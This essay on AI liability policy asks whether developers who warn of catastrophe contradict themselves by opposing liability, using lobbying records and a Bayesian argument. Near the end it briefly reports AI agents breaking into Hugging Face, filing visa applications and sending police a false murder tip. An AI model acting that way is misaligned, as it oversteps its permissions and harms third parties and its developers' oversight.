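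The surgeon's position is consistent, but it gives AI companies only limited support. Her patient agreed to the risk and hoped to benefit, while the victims of a biological attack did neither. She would also have to pay if she had been careless, so her example is an argument against strict liability but does not help a developer that wants protection from negligence claims.

Anthropic has addressed a related charge, that it is inconsistent in building a technology it considers dangerous. Lawfare quotes the company calling this "a calculated bet", on the theory that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. That theory explains why Anthropic builds AI, but not who should pay if the bet fails. Someone who risks other people's safety has a fairly strong duty to compensate them if they are harmed.

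A developer would contradict itself if it warned that criminals might use its model to make a biological weapon and then told a court that nobody could have foreseen such misuse. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that the companies that warn most honestly also create the most evidence against themselves, and expect company lawyers to press for less candour. They add that a developer could cite the same warnings to show that it took the danger seriously.

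Under a negligence rule, a company's warning about a danger would help show that it had been careful if it then built good safeguards, but could help victims win punitive damages if it released the model with weak ones. A company that sincerely believed in the danger might therefore oppose liability partly because it wanted to speak freely. That concern would be a better argument for protecting warnings and test results than for protecting careless conduct.

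The claim that developers cannot control misuse is also hard to reconcile with some of their safety statements. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a developer's safeguards and testing determine whether criminals can use its AI system to launch a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. If that is right, a developer shares responsibility for preventing the attack. Anthropic accepted this responsibility in 2024, when it proposed that developers share liability for some catastrophes. Google, not Anthropic, made the argument about control, so neither company has contradicted itself on this point.

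### Is it bad faith?

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI's complaints about SB 1047 "don't seem in good faith". They argued that federal efforts were too weak to replace the bill, that OpenAI knew this, and that Congress did not intend to pass serious rules. If Congress ever did, it could override California's law. They also pointed out that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. They called it contrived to warn that developers would leave California, because OpenAI had said the same about Europe and its AI Act, and developers had not left.

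Digital Trends reports that OpenAI objected to what a spokesperson called a "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047". In a later letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI again called for consistent federal rules.

The point about voluntary commitments is weaker than it seems, because a company may fully intend to keep a promise and still not want California's attorney general to sue over whether it did. The point about federal law is stronger. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI listed three federal bills it supported, none of which would have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute formal backing from Congress, and the others concerned research resources and AI education.

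OpenAI's later actions offer a partial test of the two men's suspicion. If the company had objected only to state regulation, it might have asked for a federal law about as strict as SB 1047. Instead, in 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership and protection from liability, which supports the suspicion. But in 2026 it endorsed Illinois's SB 315, a state law that requires audits. OpenAI may have become more willing to accept binding rules, or it may have decided that a modest state law was better than a stricter one.

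Saunders and Kokotajlo knew OpenAI well, but both had left months before it wrote its letter opposing SB 1047. They describe serious misconduct, including releasing GPT-4 in India in violation of internal safety procedures and using exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. These incidents are good reasons to distrust OpenAI's promises, but they do not show why it opposed the bill.

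The letter's contrast with Anthropic suggests that a better test of good faith is whether a company changes its position when legislators meet its objections. Anthropic asked for specific amendments, got many of them, and then concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm. OpenAI objected to states regulating frontier models at all, so no amendment to a state bill could have satisfied it.

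### Why a company that fears catastrophe might oppose liability

At least six motives could lead a company to fear a catastrophe and still oppose liability. These motives would produce different behaviour, so the companies' records can help distinguish between them.

| Possible motive | What the company would probably do |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Oppose costly rules, except those that hurt its competitors more |
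| Fear of wrongful or excessive claims | Accept liability for proven carelessness, but ask for clearer standards or a cap |
| Fear that rivals would gain | Oppose rules that bind only some companies, but accept the same rules for everyone |
| Preference for preventing harm in advance | Support compulsory testing and a government power to block models |
| Doubt that damages deter a ruinous disaster | Propose insurance or safety rules, and spend little effort fighting liability |
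| Belief that the danger comes from others' models | Accept a negligence rule, which careful companies would usually satisfy |

A company can oppose liability out of **self-interest** without doubting the danger. An executive might think there is a 1% chance that the company's model will help cause a catastrophe, and still prefer that the company not pay for it. Companies can also have financial reasons to issue warnings. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei called for a slowdown.

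Self-interest can explain almost anything a company does. It can explain opposition to a safety law as a way to save money, and support for the same law as a possible attempt to burden smaller competitors. Self-interest probably has some influence on every company here, but it can't by itself explain why they disagree.

**Fear of wrongful claims** is reasonable after a disaster with thousands of victims. Suppose an attacker uses one company's model, but nobody knows whose, and the victims sue six developers. If each spends $30 million on its defence, the five uninvolved companies lose $150 million between them. An executive who took the danger seriously could still want a quick way to get those five out of the case. That would be a reason for better rules on evidence and causation, but not for giving the sixth company immunity if it had been careless, as SB 3444 would have done.

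Competition is a better reason to oppose a state liability law than a national one. Liability could put American companies at a disadvantage because an American court may be unable to collect from a Chinese developer, but domestic rivals would usually face the same rule. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that governments and companies slow AI development together, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the agreement as hard to put into practice. Their agreement fits the theory that executives will accept a burden if their competitors share it. But a company that objects to liability only because of competition should be willing to consider federal liability for every developer that sells in the United States.

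**A preference for prevention** makes sense for someone who expects a catastrophe, because damages cannot bring back the dead. Anthropic's public statements in 2026 fit this explanation well. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted compulsory testing for risks related to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The five principles he proposed for federal legislation in November do not include compensation for victims. They are risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

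Anthropic had argued almost the reverse in 2024, when it wanted California to intervene less in advance and rely more on liability afterwards. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws had been "all that was possible", but that he was now asking for more because recent models had made the dangers undeniable.

A leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had given to lawmakers makes the company's preference for prevention look weaker. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Politico report that the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have had to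 persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim doesn't describe any protection from damages, so the draft isn't evidence that Anthropic wanted a liability shield. He also praises its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the backlash put Anthropic on the defensive. Its head of federal affairs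 conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

**Doubt about deterrence** is a weak reason to oppose liability. A company can't pay more than it owns, so an executive might reasonably think that the threat of damages wouldn't prevent a trillion-dollar disaster. But liability would then be insufficient rather than harmful, and victims would still recover something. One would expect executives who held this view to campaign for compulsory insurance or strict safety rules. Anthropic has asked for safety rules, but no leading developer appears to have made compulsory insurance a priority.

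The last explanation is that **the danger comes from other companies' models**. Kahn reports that in October 2026 Altman warned of a "coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open-source models. OpenAI had itself published open-weight models in August 2025, but it makes most of its money from hosted ones. Amodei likewise argues that well-built AI will be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

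An executive who believed this should favor negligence law, because courts would usually hold only careless developers liable. At most, the belief is a reason to oppose strict liability. Recent events also make it less convincing. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its research agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Neither of Anthropic's incidents did much damage, and none of these cases involved misuse, but they show that leading developers do not fully control their own systems.

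### Does opposing liability reveal what executives believe?

As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 200 executives believe their companies' models could cause a catastrophe, and that 70% of these believers oppose liability, along with 80% of the other executives. Then 70 believers and 80 non-believers oppose it. If we know only that an executive opposes liability, the probability that they believe in the danger is 70 out of 150, or about 47%. It was 50% before we knew their position, so their opposition is very weak evidence of what they believe.

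Statisticians call this method Bayes' rule. It multiplies the original odds by the **likelihood ratio**, which is how often believers do the thing in question divided by how often non-believers do it. The original odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 70 to 80, so the new odds are 7 to 8.

Opposition would be much stronger evidence of disbelief if believers rarely opposed liability. If only 20% of them did, the probability of belief would fall to 20%. But believers have many reasons to oppose it, as described above, so a large gap between their rate of opposition and that of sceptics seems unlikely. Not all sceptics oppose liability, either. David Sacks, who scorned Amodei's call for a slowdown, wrote that companies should "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product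 Liability*.

A request for a shield that covers only catastrophes is stronger evidence that an executive believes one could happen. Such a shield is worth little to someone who is sure that no catastrophe will happen, but about $20 million a year to someone who thinks the company has a 0.1% chance each year of losing $20 billion in one. Suppose that 30 of 100 executives who believe a catastrophe could happen seek this shield, as do 10 of 100 who don't. Believers then make up 30 of the 40 who seek it, so learning that an executive seeks it raises the probability that they are a believer from 50% to 75%.

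An executive's request for immunity makes it more likely that the executive takes the danger seriously, so it does not prove that the warnings were marketing. It also makes the executive's position harder to defend morally, because victims would have to bear a loss that the executive considered a real possibility.

An executive who considers the danger imaginary might still seek the shield. Investors might demand it before buying shares, or insurers might refuse to cover catastrophes. The executive might also worry that a jury would blame the company for an attack its model had nothing to do with. If these pressures led 25% of non-believers to seek the shield, the probability that an executive who sought it believed in the danger would be only 55%. If they led 30% to seek it, the request would not be evidence either way.

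The result also depends on the starting estimate. Under the original figures of 30% and 10%, someone who assumed that only 20% of executives believed in the danger would put the chance at about 43% for an executive who had sought the shield.

The 75% figure should not be applied to OpenAI's support for SB 3444. The company later denied having endorsed the bill's liability shield, and a company that doubted its models could cause a catastrophe could have backed the bill for its other provisions. Even if OpenAI did want the shield, that would suggest only that someone there thought a catastrophe likely enough to plan for, and a one-in-a-thousand chance might be enough.

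By the same reasoning, a company that accepts liability for catastrophes may not believe they could happen. If its executives are sure that none will, the promise costs them almost nothing, so Anthropic's 2024 proposal does not prove that it believed its own warnings. Precautions that cost money every year are better evidence. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he also writes that many people joined the company because of its responsible practices, so even a sceptical executive might have paid for some of those practices to recruit staff.

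### How the companies differ

Anthropic has warned of catastrophe more often than most companies, but the charge that it also rejects liability does not fit it well. In 2024 it offered to share liability for some catastrophes, and in 2026 it opposed the liability shield in SB 3444. It also supported binding laws in California and Illinois. The better criticism is that its own draft bill was weaker than its warnings seemed to require.

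Musk fits the charge even less. He supported SB 1047, although he called it a "tough call", according to Fortune (2024).

Of the companies whose leaders have warned loudly about catastrophe, OpenAI comes closest to holding both positions. It opposed SB 1047 and asked for liability protections in 2025. Its later support for Illinois's SB 315 could mean that it prefers prevention, or that it would rather risk a modest penalty than a large judgment.

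In 2025 Google asked that developers not bear responsibility for misuse, and it opposed SB 1047. It has accepted some oversight by signing the EU's code of practice for AI models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic presumably supported the proposal, since it has supported similar rules elsewhere. If so, Google and OpenAI were resisting a rule meant to prevent harm, and a preference for prevention would not explain their position.

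Meta comes closest to rejecting both liability and other binding duties, since it opposed SB 1047 and declined to sign the EU's code. But its leaders have said the least about catastrophe. The Nation (2024) called the industry's campaign against SB 1047 a "real mask-off moment" and quoted LeCun asking whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". That description does not fit LeCun, who had never claimed to fear an AI catastrophe. He may be wrong about the danger, but his view is consistent with his opposition to the bill.

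These comparisons are all between companies' public positions, and a company's lobbying may not match what any of its executives privately believes. Hassabis runs Google's AI laboratory, for example, but he may not have written or agreed with everything Google told the White House about liability. Lawyers, policy staff, investors and trade groups all influence such statements. In December 2026 Amodei said that he had not read the federal bill text his own staff had prepared and that they had gone beyond what he intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Anthropic is still responsible for what it gives to lawmakers, but the draft is poor evidence of what Amodei himself thinks about the danger.
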